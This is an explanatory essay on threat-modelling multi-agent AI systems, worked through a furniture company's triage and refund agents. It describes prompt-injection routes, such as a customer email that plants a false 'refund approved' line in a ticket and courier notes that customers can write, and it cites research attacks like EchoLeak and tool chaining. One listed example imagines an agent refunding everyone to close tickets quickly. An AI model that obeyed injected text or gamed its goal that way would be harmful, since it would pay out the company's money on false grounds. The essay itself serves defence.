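The furniture company also sells to the public, and two of its teams use agents to handle complaints. The support team owns a triage agent that reads customers' emails, a ticket store where the agent files each complaint, and the outbound mail service. The payments team owns a refund agent and the payment interface that sends refunds. The refund agent reads tickets and asks an outside courier what happened to each delivery. The courier answers in free text, such as "left with neighbour at no. 14". Both agents can send mail to customers.

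### Back from effects, forward from outsiders

The analyst starts by listing the effects that matter: money moved, data sent out and records changed. Microsoft likewise advises starting with what needs protecting and asking which actions the system should never take. In the refund system, the main effects are payments and outgoing mail. A change to a customer's bank details would also belong on the list. A wrong ticket does little harm until someone acts on it, so the analyst can treat the ticket store as an intermediate point on the paths to these effects.

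A ready-made list of dangerous operations is a poor substitute for mapping the system. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) points out that agent tools can contain the same command-running operation and still differ in how safe they are. Similarly, sending mail to a fixed internal address is much less risky than sending it to an address the model chooses.

The analyst then works back from each effect. Only the refund agent can call the payment interface, and its prompt includes the tickets and the courier's text. The triage agent writes the tickets after reading customers' emails, which anyone can send. Working back also leads to the people who can edit each agent's standing instructions and to the system that installs new versions of the agents.

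Next, the analyst starts from every place where an outsider can write and follows the text forward. Real maps have gaps, so this can reveal effects that nobody listed, in addition to the forgotten inputs found by working backward. For example, someone listing the ways data could leave Copilot might not have thought of images. Following a reply into the employee's browser would have led them to the automatic image loading that EchoLeak used.

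The analyst should check the running system as well as the diagrams. Microsoft recommends modelling the system as it operates, "not the simplified version of design docs". Network logs, settings files and the list of tokens in use can reveal connections missing from the diagrams.

### Four things to record on each connection

For each connection, the analyst records what data passes and who can write it, whose authority the caller uses, what persists, and who owns each end. The record for the refund system might look like this.

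| Connection | Data, and who can write it | Authority used | What persists | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email → triage agent | Any text, from anyone | Support's token for reading mail | The email | Customer, support |
| Triage agent → mail | A reply and an address, both open to influence from the email | Support's token for sending mail | The sent message | Support, support |
| Triage agent → ticket store | A summary that can include the customer's words | Support's token for writing tickets | The ticket | Support, support |
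| Ticket store → refund agent | The same summary | Payments' token for reading tickets | The ticket, which the agent may read again | Support, payments |
| Courier → refund agent | Free text from drivers and perhaps others | Payments' account with the courier | Possibly a saved copy | Courier, payments |
| Refund agent → payment | An amount and a card | Payments' token for refunds | The refund | Payments, payments |
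| Refund agent → mail | A message and an address | Payments' token for the mail service | The sent message | Payments, support |

Someone other than the sender may be able to write the data. Suppose the courier's website lets recipients add delivery instructions, which appear in the text the refund agent reads. A dishonest customer could claim in an email that a table never arrived and add "parcel lost, refund approved" to the delivery instructions. The refund agent would then see two sources that appear to confirm each other, although the customer wrote both.

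Authority needs its own column because the payment interface receives the payments team's token whatever text led to the call. Some tokens can record whom an agent is acting for. Recording the user's original request also helps. In Snyk's web page attack, the user had asked only for a summary of a page, but nothing separated that request from the later reading and sending of a private file. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* lists this among the failures in the attack.

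Text and permissions can both persist. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model*, which covers a set of programs for controlling agents, warns that the toolkit doesn't revoke credentials an agent keeps from one task to the next. An agent may therefore have more access late in a session than its current task needs.

The last column shows where people need to talk to each other. Four of the seven connections have different owners at each end, so neither owner can decide alone what may pass through the connection.

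### Shared stores, logs and registries

Two agents can be connected without exchanging messages, as OpenAI's test agents were through their package service. The analyst should therefore draw a connection wherever one agent can write something that another reads. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that maps agents this way from their source code. If one agent writes to a shared store and another reads from it, the program draws an arrow from the first agent to the store and another from the store to the second agent.

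*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) also links agents through the resources they share. It treats delegation between agents as a two-way link, because the returned results can influence the agent that asked for them. The paper cautions that its measure of influence describes a risk in how a system is configured and isn't evidence that any data has flowed.

Logs are easy to overlook because engineers tend to think of them as the end of a data path. If the support team adds an agent that reads error logs and suggests fixes, a customer's words in an error message become part of that agent's prompt. Text that one agent fetches can also reach another through a cache, which stores copies of data to save time.

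Registries belong on the map too, because they can determine which service an agent contacts. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its abilities and address. Huang and Habler (2025), in *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*, warn that an attacker can publish a card in a trusted company's name. If the refund agent found the courier's agent this way, a false card could cause it to send its questions to an impostor.

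### Published lists of trust boundaries

Several groups have published lists of the trust boundaries in agent systems, and an analyst can use these lists to check a map for gaps. The table compares three of them.

| Boundary | Chen and colleagues | Truong-Le and colleagues | Microsoft's toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside content to agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model's plan to action | Yes | No | No |
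| Agent to tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent to agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's software to the system it runs on | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memory to later sessions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suppliers and registries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The differences are partly in labelling. Microsoft's document, for example, covers retrieved text and memory under "attack surfaces", and Truong-Le and colleagues present their list as only the key boundaries. Still, an analyst who used only Chen and colleagues' list might forget messages between agents, and one who used only Microsoft's might forget that saved notes can carry an attack into a later session.

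Only agent-to-tool connections and suppliers appear on all three lists, and researchers have given suppliers little attention. Of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 17 dealt with content reaching an agent and only 2 with registries and the supply chain. Both were earlier engineering work that didn't study agents.

Other frameworks divide the system into layers or attack surfaces. MAESTRO, which Huang and Habler use, has seven layers, including models, data, infrastructure and monitoring. Layers help a team check that it has considered each kind of technology, but they don't show the order in which text moves from one owner to another. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists four attack surfaces, including the "composition surface" created when several servers, tools and agents work together. The paper is right to include this surface, but the analyst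 still has to find out which components work together.

None of the three lists in the table includes a boundary between two teams in the same company. The connection from the ticket store to the refund agent could count as outside content or as a tool's reply, but someone on the payments team may not think of a colleague's database as "outside".

### Where to stop

Without a limit, the map would grow to include the courier's software suppliers and the banks behind the payment interface. The analyst can stop tracing where a check that doesn't depend on the model enforces a stated property. They can also stop at an outside party if they write down their assumptions about it and name someone responsible for them.

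Suppose the payment interface only allows refunds to the card that paid for the order, up to the amount of the original payment. A prompt can't change these limits, so the analyst can rule out refunds to a stranger without looking further. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes a similar point using the example of a customer service desk. The company expects customers to mislead its staff sometimes, so its systems have fixed rules that limit how much anyone can refund.

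But a customer who received the table could still persuade the agents to refund their own card. Because the check enforces only one property, the analyst should record which property each stopping point covers. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) uses the same idea in software that searches for dangerous paths. Each of its policies names a source, a forbidden destination and the conditions that make a path acceptable. For private data, these conditions are sanitisation, explicit authorisation or declassification (a decision that the data no longer needs protection).

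Sanitisation counts as a stopping point only if it works for every form the data can take, which Copilot's link filter didn't. A classifier doesn't count, because attackers can reword their way past it. Human approval is also less reliable than it looks, because people can make unsafe decisions under time pressure, a risk Microsoft says its toolkit doesn't eliminate. It's safer to record approval as an assumption and make someone responsible for checking that reviewers still read what they approve.

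Each assumption needs an owner, or everyone may believe that someone else has checked it. An unchecked assumption led to Anthropic's four incidents. Suppose the payments team writes down its assumption that only drivers can add text to the courier's replies, and makes one of its engineers responsible for checking it. The engineer can ask the courier, find out about the delivery instructions and correct the map.

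This way of stopping is only for parties that the company can't inspect. The payments team can't examine the courier's software, but it can ask the support team how tickets get written, so "We trust the tickets" is not a good enough reason to stop.

### Five paths and two teams

Text written by an outsider can reach a payment or an outgoing email by five paths. The table shows which of these paths each team would find if it mapped only its own application and the payments team trusted the tickets.

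| Path | In support's model | In payments' model |
|---|---|---|
| Customer email → triage agent → mail | Yes | No |
| Courier text → refund agent → payment | No | Yes |
| Courier text → refund agent → mail | No | Yes |
| Customer email → triage agent → ticket store → refund agent → payment | No | No |
| Customer email → triage agent → ticket store → refund agent → mail | No | No |

The support team's map ends at the ticket store, which looks like a harmless place to save text, and the payments team's map starts there, with tickets that a colleague's system produced. Neither team follows a customer's words from the email to the refund. The two missing paths are also among the easiest to attack, because anyone can email the company.

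Real attacks on groups of agents can have the same structure. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, describes an attack in which outside content passes through trusted parties until it reaches an agent allowed to write code or send email.

The payments team could find the danger without a joint map by treating everything that enters its application as untrusted. It would then see that a ticket can lead to a payment or an email. This is a good default, and it fits Shostack's advice to keep threat models small. But the payments team still wouldn't know who could write the tickets, and the support team wouldn't know that its tickets could trigger payments. The support team might later start creating tickets from a public web form without realising that this gives strangers another route to the refund agent.

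A joint map can also lead to a better fix. If both teams see the whole path, the support team could put the order number in a separate field, and the payments team could decide whether the refund agent needs the customer's words at all.

### Finding paths by graph search

A person can find five paths by eye, but larger maps need a program. The program treats each part of the system as a node and each connection as an arrow. It can then find the paths with depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it goes before trying another.

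The program starts at the customer's email and goes to the triage agent, then to mail. Mail is on the list of effects, so the program records a path. It then returns to the triage agent and follows the other arrow to the ticket store and the refund agent. From there it records one path to payment and another to mail. It starts again from the courier's text, reaches the refund agent and records two more paths. The program never visits the same node twice on one path, so it can't get stuck in a loop.

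The search is easy to repeat when the system changes. Suppose the refund agent can now add notes to tickets, and the triage agent reads those notes before it replies to customers. The program would find a sixth path, from the courier's text through the refund agent, the ticket store and the triage agent to mail.

Security engineers already used programs such as MulVAL to analyse computer networks. MulVAL applies rules to facts about a network to work out what an attacker could do. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) extended MulVAL to AI agents in *ATAG* and tried the extended version on a trip planner and an email responder. They added a separate type of fact for agents that exchange data through shared storage.

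*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mapped five open-source coding agents as graphs that included their existing defences. It searched these graphs for paths connecting attacker-writable locations with operations such as running commands or reading files, then tested the paths on the running agents. The tests confirmed 44 vulnerabilities from 70 paths. The program also found 15 of 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, another open-source agent, while the same AI model working without the graph found at most two in each of three attempts. This is good evidence that a graph helps, but the program missed five known vulnerabilities, so an empty search result doesn't prove a system safe.

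### Connections that appear in no source file

Finding out which arrows belong in a graph is much harder than searching it. *Agent Smith in Action* gives the example of a server with two tools. One runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, such as deleting files, and the other writes files. An attacker can use the second to write a script that deletes files, then have the first run it. Neither tool's code calls the other, so ordinary source code analysis finds no connection between them.

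The researchers therefore had a language model consider each ordered pair of tools on a server and judge whether the first could supply data to the second or enable its later use. In a sample of 100 servers, this search reported 20 dangerous chains, and people reproduced 19 of them. When the researchers ran only the last tool in each of those 19, none of the harmful effects occurred, so a reviewer who tested that tool alone would probably have missed the problem.

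Filters kept false alarms low but also removed real chains. Without them, the program reported 96 chains, and people confirmed 27 of them. A team that mainly wants to avoid missing a real chain might accept the extra work of checking the other 69.

Programs also need a limit on path length. If each of ten tools can pass data to all the others, they can form about 9.9 million chains of two or more tools. *Agent Smith in Action* covers chains of at most four tools, which would leave 5,850. But a short limit can remove paths that cross between teams. In the refund system, a limit of three arrows would hide the two paths that neither team sees, which have four arrows each, and keep the other three, which have two each.

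Merging similar paths can also hide some of them. Lv and colleagues keep only one path from each group with the same starting point, effect and weaknesses. This saves testing time, but *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* argues for keeping paths from different skills separate, because different people may be responsible for fixing them. Two of the refund system's paths run from a customer's email to outgoing mail. The support team can fix one alone, but the other also involves the payments team.

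None of these studies tests a search across several companies' services, and Lv and colleagues' method also needs an agent's source code and settings. A company can use such programs to map the parts it owns, but people will have to draw most of the arrows between organisations.

### Tools discovered at run time

A search can only follow arrows between nodes that are already on the map. An agent that discovers tools while it is running may use one that nobody knew about when the analyst drew the map. Some systems also choose during the task which agents will work together. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) notes that security-relevant relationships can then change during execution, which makes it harder to decide who has permission to do what and to trace where data came from.

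The analyst can add a node for "any tool the agent might find" and assume the worst, that an outsider controls its replies and that it can send data anywhere. Adding one such node to the refund agent raises the number of paths in the system from five to nine, because the unknown tool's text can reach payment and mail, and customers' emails and the courier's text can reach the unknown tool.

Wang, Hou and colleagues' program includes every route that the code permits, so its results are possible routes rather than confirmed attacks. Of 5,399 public agent programs, 238 (4.4%) had at least one route by which text in a prompt could influence a sensitive tool.

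If an agent can find many unknown tools, assuming the worst about them is safe but not very informative, because the map then connects almost every component to every other. The map becomes more useful if the company limits the agent to an approved list of tools. The list still needs an owner, and someone has to revise the map when the list changes.

### Suppliers that disclose little

Even when an analyst knows which services an agent uses, the services' owners may not explain what happens inside them. *Agent Smith in Action* says descriptions are often a poor guide, because developers can omit them, and the ones they write often don't mention behaviour that matters for security. The researchers had the source code of every server they studied, but their program still couldn't match 10.7% of the tools to the code that ran them. A customer of a closed service usually has no code to examine.

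The payments team could ask the courier who can write the free text, how long the courier keeps the team's questions, whether it passes them to another company or AI model, and whether its software opens web addresses that appear in messages. The last question matters because EchoLeak depended on a service that fetched outside pages. With the courier's permission, the team could also include a harmless web address in a test message and see whether anything opens it.

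A team can answer some of these questions with hardware. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys confidential computing, in which a processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can prove to outsiders which code is running. If the courier offered this, the payments team could confirm that the courier hadn't changed its program, but not who typed a delivery note. In the designs surveyed, the hardware also doesn't protect outside tools and services.

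When a supplier gives no answer, the analyst has to decide what to assume. Assuming that anyone can write the courier's text adds little work, since the refund agent shouldn't follow instructions in it anyway. Assuming the worst about the bank that carries out the refunds would be much less useful, because then no check inside the company could make refunds safe. The payments team might instead assume that the bank carries out each refund exactly as requested, and have someone compare its statements with the requests every day.

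## Finding the threats on the map

The refund system's map shows where text and authority can travel, but the analyst still has to work out what could go wrong. Several methods exist for this, and they are easiest to compare when applied to the same path. The path starts when a customer's email reaches the triage agent, which writes a ticket. The refund agent then reads the ticket, checks with the courier and calls the payment interface.

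Suppose two things can go wrong on this path, a false approval and a neighbour mistake. In the false approval, a customer who has received a €400 table emails to say it never came. The email includes a line that makes the triage agent write "refund approved by support" in the ticket, and the refund agent pays. In the neighbour mistake, nobody cheats. A customer asks where their table is. The courier has recorded "left with neighbour at no. 14", but the refund agent treats the table as lost. The customer gets €400 back and collects the table that evening.

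### STRIDE on each connection

To apply STRIDE to a connection, the analyst considers all six types of threat for an arrow on the data-flow diagram together with whatever is at each end, and lists the threats for that arrow. The table lists the threats for the arrow from the ticket store to the refund agent.

| Threat | What could happen when the refund agent reads a ticket |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Another program files a ticket that appears to come from the triage agent. |
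| Tampering | Someone edits a ticket after the triage agent has written it. |
| Repudiation | A customer denies asking for a refund, and the ticket doesn't record which email it came from. |
| Information disclosure | The refund agent reads another customer's ticket and quotes it in an email. |
| Denial of service | Thousands of junk complaints hold up the real ones. |
| Elevation of privilege | A customer's words in the ticket lead the refund agent to make a payment that the customer had no right to order. |

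The last row covers the false approval, but a payments team that trusts the tickets and labels the arrow only "ticket from support" would probably miss that threat.

The analyst may also skip the arrow. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) draws eight trust boundaries in a healthcare system and treats data that crosses one as a possible attack path. It assumes that data moving inside a boundary is secure because the parts there trust each other. If the furniture company drew a single boundary around all its systems, the same assumption would remove the ticket arrow from the analysis.

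Checking one arrow at a time can also miss an attack like EchoLeak, which uses several parts in turn. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) therefore recommends applying STRIDE to the whole attack path. For the refund system, this means treating the route from email to payment as one connection between a stranger and the company's money, which makes elevation of privilege hard to overlook.

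STRIDE is much less useful for finding the neighbour mistake. Nobody involved pretends to be someone else, alters a record or gains a permission, so an analyst could fill in every row of the STRIDE table for every arrow on the map and still miss it.

### Whether STRIDE fails for agents

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that STRIDE is a good starting point but doesn't cover attacks on machine learning, unpredictable behaviour or the effects of several agents interacting. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps STRIDE's six categories but broadens them, so that tampering includes contaminating a model's training data and elevation of privilege includes jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). It also has analysts mark "probabilistic trust boundaries" on the diagram. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds AI-specific threats to STRIDE and uses AI models to read the diagram and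 produce the threat model.

By contrast, Shostack (2026) argues in *PHANTOM-B* that ordinary data-flow diagrams can show language models and MCP servers without new symbols, and that STRIDE still applies to the whole system. But he accepts that STRIDE may not always cover the threats particular to language models. For the parts of a system that use one, he adds eight prompts for the analyst, including prompt injection, hallucination and over-reliance on the model. These help the analyst think of specific problems, which don't have to be filed under the right heading.

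The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. The security company Bishop Fox, in *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), attributes the difficulty to the assumption that each part of a system has a fixed role, since an agent can act as a user, a service and a data pipeline at once. It recommends using STRIDE together with a newer method. SAS's *Threat modeling for agentic systems* (2025) suggests marking a "goal boundary" on the diagram wherever agents with different goals exchange information about those goals that someone needs to validate.

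A better diagram and a longer view are enough to find the false approval. In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg described the same kind of fault, in which a server uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. If the arrow from the ticket store is labelled "customers can write this", an analyst can find the threat with the original six categories. New categories wouldn't help an analyst who believes that only colleagues write tickets.

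A method designed for AI systems can also miss threats to agents. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three AI-specific methods to a real system that handles customer email, and the one modelled on STRIDE didn't list prompt injection.

STRIDE needs a supplement for mistakes such as the neighbour one. Shostack's prompts about hallucination and which decisions the model makes would probably lead an analyst to that kind of mistake. The critics are right that STRIDE leaves things out, but that is a reason to add to it. For attack paths, the diagram usually matters more than the list of categories.

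### MAESTRO's seven layers

Bishop Fox recommends MAESTRO, the layered framework that Huang and Habler use, alongside the older STRIDE. MAESTRO stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published it in February 2025. The analyst sorts the system into the seven layers, uses a prepared list to find threats in each, and then looks for threats that cross layers. The analyst then scores each threat by likelihood and impact, plans fixes for the worst, and keeps watching for new threats after the team has made the fixes.

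| Layer | In the refund system | A threat to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The agents as customers and employees use them | A customer changes what an agent is trying to do. |
| 6. Security and compliance | An AI fraud checker, if the company has one | An attacker feeds the checker misleading examples. |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and test results | Customers' private details end up in the logs. |
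| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The cloud machines that run the agents | An attacker takes over a machine and moves to others. |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that runs each agent's loop | A library contains malicious code. |
| 2. Data operations | The ticket store and saved courier replies | Someone plants false text in the store. |
| 1. Foundation models | The language models | A hidden trigger makes a model misbehave. |

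The layers help an analyst find threats that tracing customers' emails would never reveal, such as a malicious library or a model with a hidden trigger. They are less useful for finding the false approval, because changing an agent's goal falls under layer 7 and planting false text falls under layer 2, so the analyst has to connect the two.

Looking for cross-layer threats is supposed to reveal attacks that spread from one part of a system to another. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into a running agent through layer 4 and puts malicious data into its store in layer 2, which then corrupts the next update of the model in layer 1. But the triage agent and the refund agent belong to the same layers, so the handover between them is easy to miss. An analyst might still notice it through Huang's entry on "goal misalignment cascades", in which one agent's wrong goal spreads to others.

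The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a scanner whose developers added more tracing to MAESTRO. They record where in the layers a behaviour begins and what it affects downstream, because they needed more information than a layer label alone.

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies OWASP's list of agent threats to systems with several agents. According to Schneider, it lists four properties for analysts to consider: unpredictable output, autonomy, how the company manages agents' identities, and communication between agents. On the refund path, the last two lead the analyst to notice that the refund agent pays with the payments team's token no matter who wrote the ticket, and that it treats the triage agent's summary as trusted.

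*MAESTRO*, an online playbook based on the OWASP guide, recommends using the layers alongside OWASP's threats, not in place of them. It calls the method overkill for a single call to a model that has no tools, memory or autonomy. It also warns that when several agents produce a result together, people may be unable to tell which agent contributed which step. After a false approval, an investigator might not know whether the word "approved" came from an employee, the triage agent or the customer.

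Most of MAESTRO's listed threats involve an attacker, so the neighbour mistake doesn't fit well anywhere. Shostack rates MAESTRO as very hard to learn, although his paper promotes his own alternative and he says he hasn't evaluated its level of detail.

### Lists of known threats

An analyst can compare the map with a list of threats and decide which ones could happen in their system. This gives them a set of named risks and suggestions for dealing with them. OWASP released such a list for agents in December 2025, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario introduce in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

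| Entry | What it could mean in the refund system |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An email makes the triage agent write a false approval. |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The refund agent uses its mail tool to send order details to a stranger. |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The refund agent uses the payments team's token to do what a customer wants. |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker takes over the courier's service. |
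| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Nothing, as long as neither agent can run code. |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | An old ticket with false information influences a later decision. |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | The refund agent can't tell whether the triage agent really wrote a ticket. |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | The triage agent copies an order number wrongly and the refund agent refunds that order. |
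| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing summary persuades an employee to approve a bad refund. |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The refund agent starts refunding everyone because this closes tickets quickly. |

The list is quick to use and would introduce memory poisoning to a team that had never heard of it. But the false approval involves goal hijacking, misuse of privilege and a cascade. A team that records these as three separate risks may assign them to three people, none of whom looks at the whole path. The announcement gives real examples for six entries, such as EchoLeak for goal hijacking. It gives none for insecure communication between agents or cascading failures, the two entries about problems passing from one agent to another.

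Teams can also read the same entry differently. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe rogue agents (ASI10) in terms of misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, while Schneider's slides describe them as agents that nobody approved but everyone relies on. A team could check for unapproved agents, mark ASI10 as covered and never consider an approved agent that behaves badly.

MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, is a more detailed catalogue of attacks on AI systems, grouped by what the attacker is trying to achieve. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment* built its threat list from ATLAS, then added entries from OWASP's older list for language models and ordinary computer attacks. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* considers ATLAS better suited to companies that use or run a model than to those that train one, so it is a reasonable choice for the furniture company.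 Shostack warns that ATLAS takes a lot of effort to learn and use, and that most of its attacker goals also appear in MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend OWASP's material and ATLAS for threat modelling. They caution that ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models concentrate on weaknesses in models, so these may miss attacks unique to agents. OWASP's newer list is an improvement, but any list covers only the threats its contributors had thought of.

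Companies can also match threats to audit requirements. In May 2026, OWASP matched its ten entries to AIUC-1, a standard under which outside auditors certify agents. Schneider reports that OWASP found eight areas the standard didn't fully cover, mostly where one part of a system passes something to another. Updates to the standard have since partly covered these areas, for example by requiring agents to authenticate each other. Authentication is worthwhile, but it wouldn't prevent the false approval, because the triage agent really did write the ticket.

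### Five zones and one path

Schneider's own method focuses mainly on the path. He divides an agent system into five zones: inputs, the model's planning, tool use, memory, and communication between agents. The analyst sorts the system's parts into these zones and lists the places in each where an attacker could introduce text. They then follow a specific attack from each entry point, considering at every step what would stop it and what would happen if that protection failed.

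Schneider has analysts write "evil user stories" to keep the attacks specific. Each story names a person, what they want and why. One for the refund system might read: "As a customer who has my table, I want the ticket to say that support approved my refund, so that I can keep the table and the money." He also recommends treating each agent as a possible adversary, since it could go wrong by itself or someone could hijack it. In the false approval, the refund agent is easy to overlook because it does its normal job throughout.

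The analyst can now trace the attack. The email enters through the inputs and changes the triage agent's plan. The false approval passes through the ticket store, which is both memory and a channel between agents, and changes the refund agent's plan. The refund agent then uses its payment tool. Because the zones follow the flow of text rather than the organisation chart, the analyst moves from the support team's systems to the payments team's without having to remember to do so.

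Near the end of the process, Schneider has analysts check each agent session for Willison's lethal trifecta. The refund agent has all three parts: private order records, text that strangers can influence, and a mail tool. A stranger might therefore get it to send out private data. Without the mail tool, the agent would pass the trifecta check but could still pay the dishonest customer, because the false approval needs only the stranger's text and the payment tool.

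This method finds the false approval more directly than the layers or lists do. But it depends on the analyst's imagination, so Schneider uses MAESTRO's layers afterwards to check for gaps. It also starts from malicious input, so it doesn't naturally lead to the neighbour mistake. Schneider sells security assessments that use the method, and his evidence for it comes mainly from his own consulting work.

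### An attack tree for a wrong refund

Schneider then turns the most dangerous paths into attack trees. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the steps needed to reach it underneath. Some steps must all succeed, while others are alternatives. Here is a small tree for the refund system, with invented chances of success.

- Goal: a customer gets a refund they aren't owed (either route is enough)
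  - Through a ticket (all three steps must succeed)
    - The email steers the triage agent: 0.2
    - The instruction survives into the ticket: 0.5
    - The refund agent obeys it: 0.3
  - Through text that the customer adds to the courier's record
    - The refund agent obeys it: 0.02

Nobody has measured these chances. Each one is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps did, so the analyst can multiply them. For the ticket route, this gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03, or a 3% chance of success per try.

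An attacker with a 3% chance of success per email can easily send 100 emails. If the tries are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company improves the refund agent so that it obeys only half as often, the chance per try falls to 1.5%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is still about 78%. To get that down to 5%, the company would have to cut the original 3% chance per try by a factor of nearly 60.

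Even if the company closed the ticket route completely, 100 independent tries through the courier route, each with a 2% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 87% of the time. Both routes in this tree end at the payment interface, so it is better to look for a control there. Schneider calls this choke-point ranking, which means finding the control that weakens the most paths for the least effort.

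Suppose the payment interface looks up the order and accepts a refund only if the amount matches the order record. If a ticket contains an instruction for the refund agent to pay €4,000 for a €400 table, the interface will reject the refund whatever either model does, as long as the agents can't change that record.

The false approval still passes the check, however, because the €400 the customer requests matches the amount on record. The analyst should split the tree's goal into refunds of arbitrary amounts and wrongly approved refunds within the order price. The check removes the first, but the second still has a 3% chance of success per try through the ticket route. The check does limit the loss from each refund to the price of the order.

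### Why the tries may not be independent

The 95% figure assumes that each try is independent and has the same chance of success. This is doubtful for several reasons, some of which would raise the figure and others lower it.

An attacker who sends the same email again may get much the same response. If 3% of possible wordings always work and the rest never do, an attacker who picks one at random and sends it 100 times has only a 3% chance of success. Picking a new wording at random each time raises the chance to about 95%.

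Real attackers also learn from their failures, as Lisichkin did with Google's sorting agent, so later tries can be more likely to succeed. But someone at the company may notice the tenth complaint about the same table and block the customer before the 100th try.

The steps within a single try can be related too. If both agents use the same model, wording that steers the triage agent may also be unusually likely to steer the refund agent. Suppose a tester measured the 0.3 by giving the refund agent malicious tickets picked at random. The chance might be 0.6 for the tickets that get through triage, which would double the result to 6% per try.

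The calculation is still useful for comparing changes to the design, but it doesn't forecast how many bad refunds the company will pay.

### Starting from unsafe actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a safety method that engineers use for aircraft and self-driving cars. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that it covers accidents caused by unsafe interactions between parts, even if no part has failed. Many problems with agents also arise this way. The method begins with what must not happen, so the analyst doesn't need to imagine an attacker.

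*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises the four steps of STPA. First, the analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw which parts of the system control which others and what feedback the controlling parts receive. Third, they look for control actions that could be unsafe. Fourth, they work out how each unsafe action could happen.

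The main loss in the refund system is money wrongly paid or withheld. The refund agent controls the payment interface and gets feedback from tickets, the courier's replies and payment confirmations. The analyst considers what would happen if the refund agent didn't pay, paid when it shouldn't, or paid at the wrong time.

| Unsafe action | How it could happen with no attacker |
|---|---|
| No refund for a table that never arrived | The triage agent's summary leaves out the missing delivery. |
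| A refund for a table that arrived | The refund agent misreads "left with neighbour". |
| A refund before anyone knows whether the table is lost | The courier is slow to update its record. |
| Two refunds for the same table | The payment confirmation is late, so the refund agent tries again. |

The second row contains the neighbour mistake, and the false approval belongs there too. Although only the false approval is dishonest, both lead to a refund for a table that arrived. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) argues that accidents and attacks come from the same design flaws, so a single fix may prevent both. Here, the company could allow refunds for missing deliveries only when the courier has set a separate status field to "lost". If customers can't change that field, neither a false approval in a ticket nor a misread note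 about a neighbour would be enough to get a refund.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues.

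The researchers start with the people the agent affects and what they value. The user values privacy and the colleagues value prompt notice, so leaking private information and sending a late email both count as losses. The researchers turn these into two requirements, and then into rules precise enough for a program to enforce. An email must leave out anything that should be kept private from its recipient, and every change to an event must lead directly to one email per attendee. Software outside the agent would check each tool call against such rules and could block a call, require one, allow one automatically or ask the user.

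The idea was tested in a formal model, where a program searched through possible sequences of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the program quickly found ways to leak private data, but with the rules in place it found none, and ordinary rescheduling still worked. The software for real agents had not yet been built. It would also need reliable labels showing which data was private, which many outside tools don't provide.

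STPA is good at finding which actions would be harmful, but the analyst may not think of every trick that could cause them, which is nearly the opposite of the attack tree's weakness. In a wargame that Walsh and colleagues ran with a simulated drone patrol, the defenders used STPA-Sec, a version of the method for security, and didn't anticipate 11 of the attackers' 21 ideas. One idea was to draw a drone off its route with ambiguous signals, which it investigated automatically. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend both STPA and STPA-Sec for agents, and a related method called CAST for investigating incidents.

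### Ranking threats when the chances are unknown

Any of these methods can produce more threats than a team has time to fix. Many teams rank them by multiplying likelihood by impact. *STRIDE-AI* gives each threat a risk score and treats anything above 20 as critical. But someone has to estimate the likelihood. A post on Shostack + Friends Blog says that readers of AI risk guidance can't complete some of the tasks it sets, including estimating what an attacker will do, because they may know no more about it than the people who wrote the guidance.

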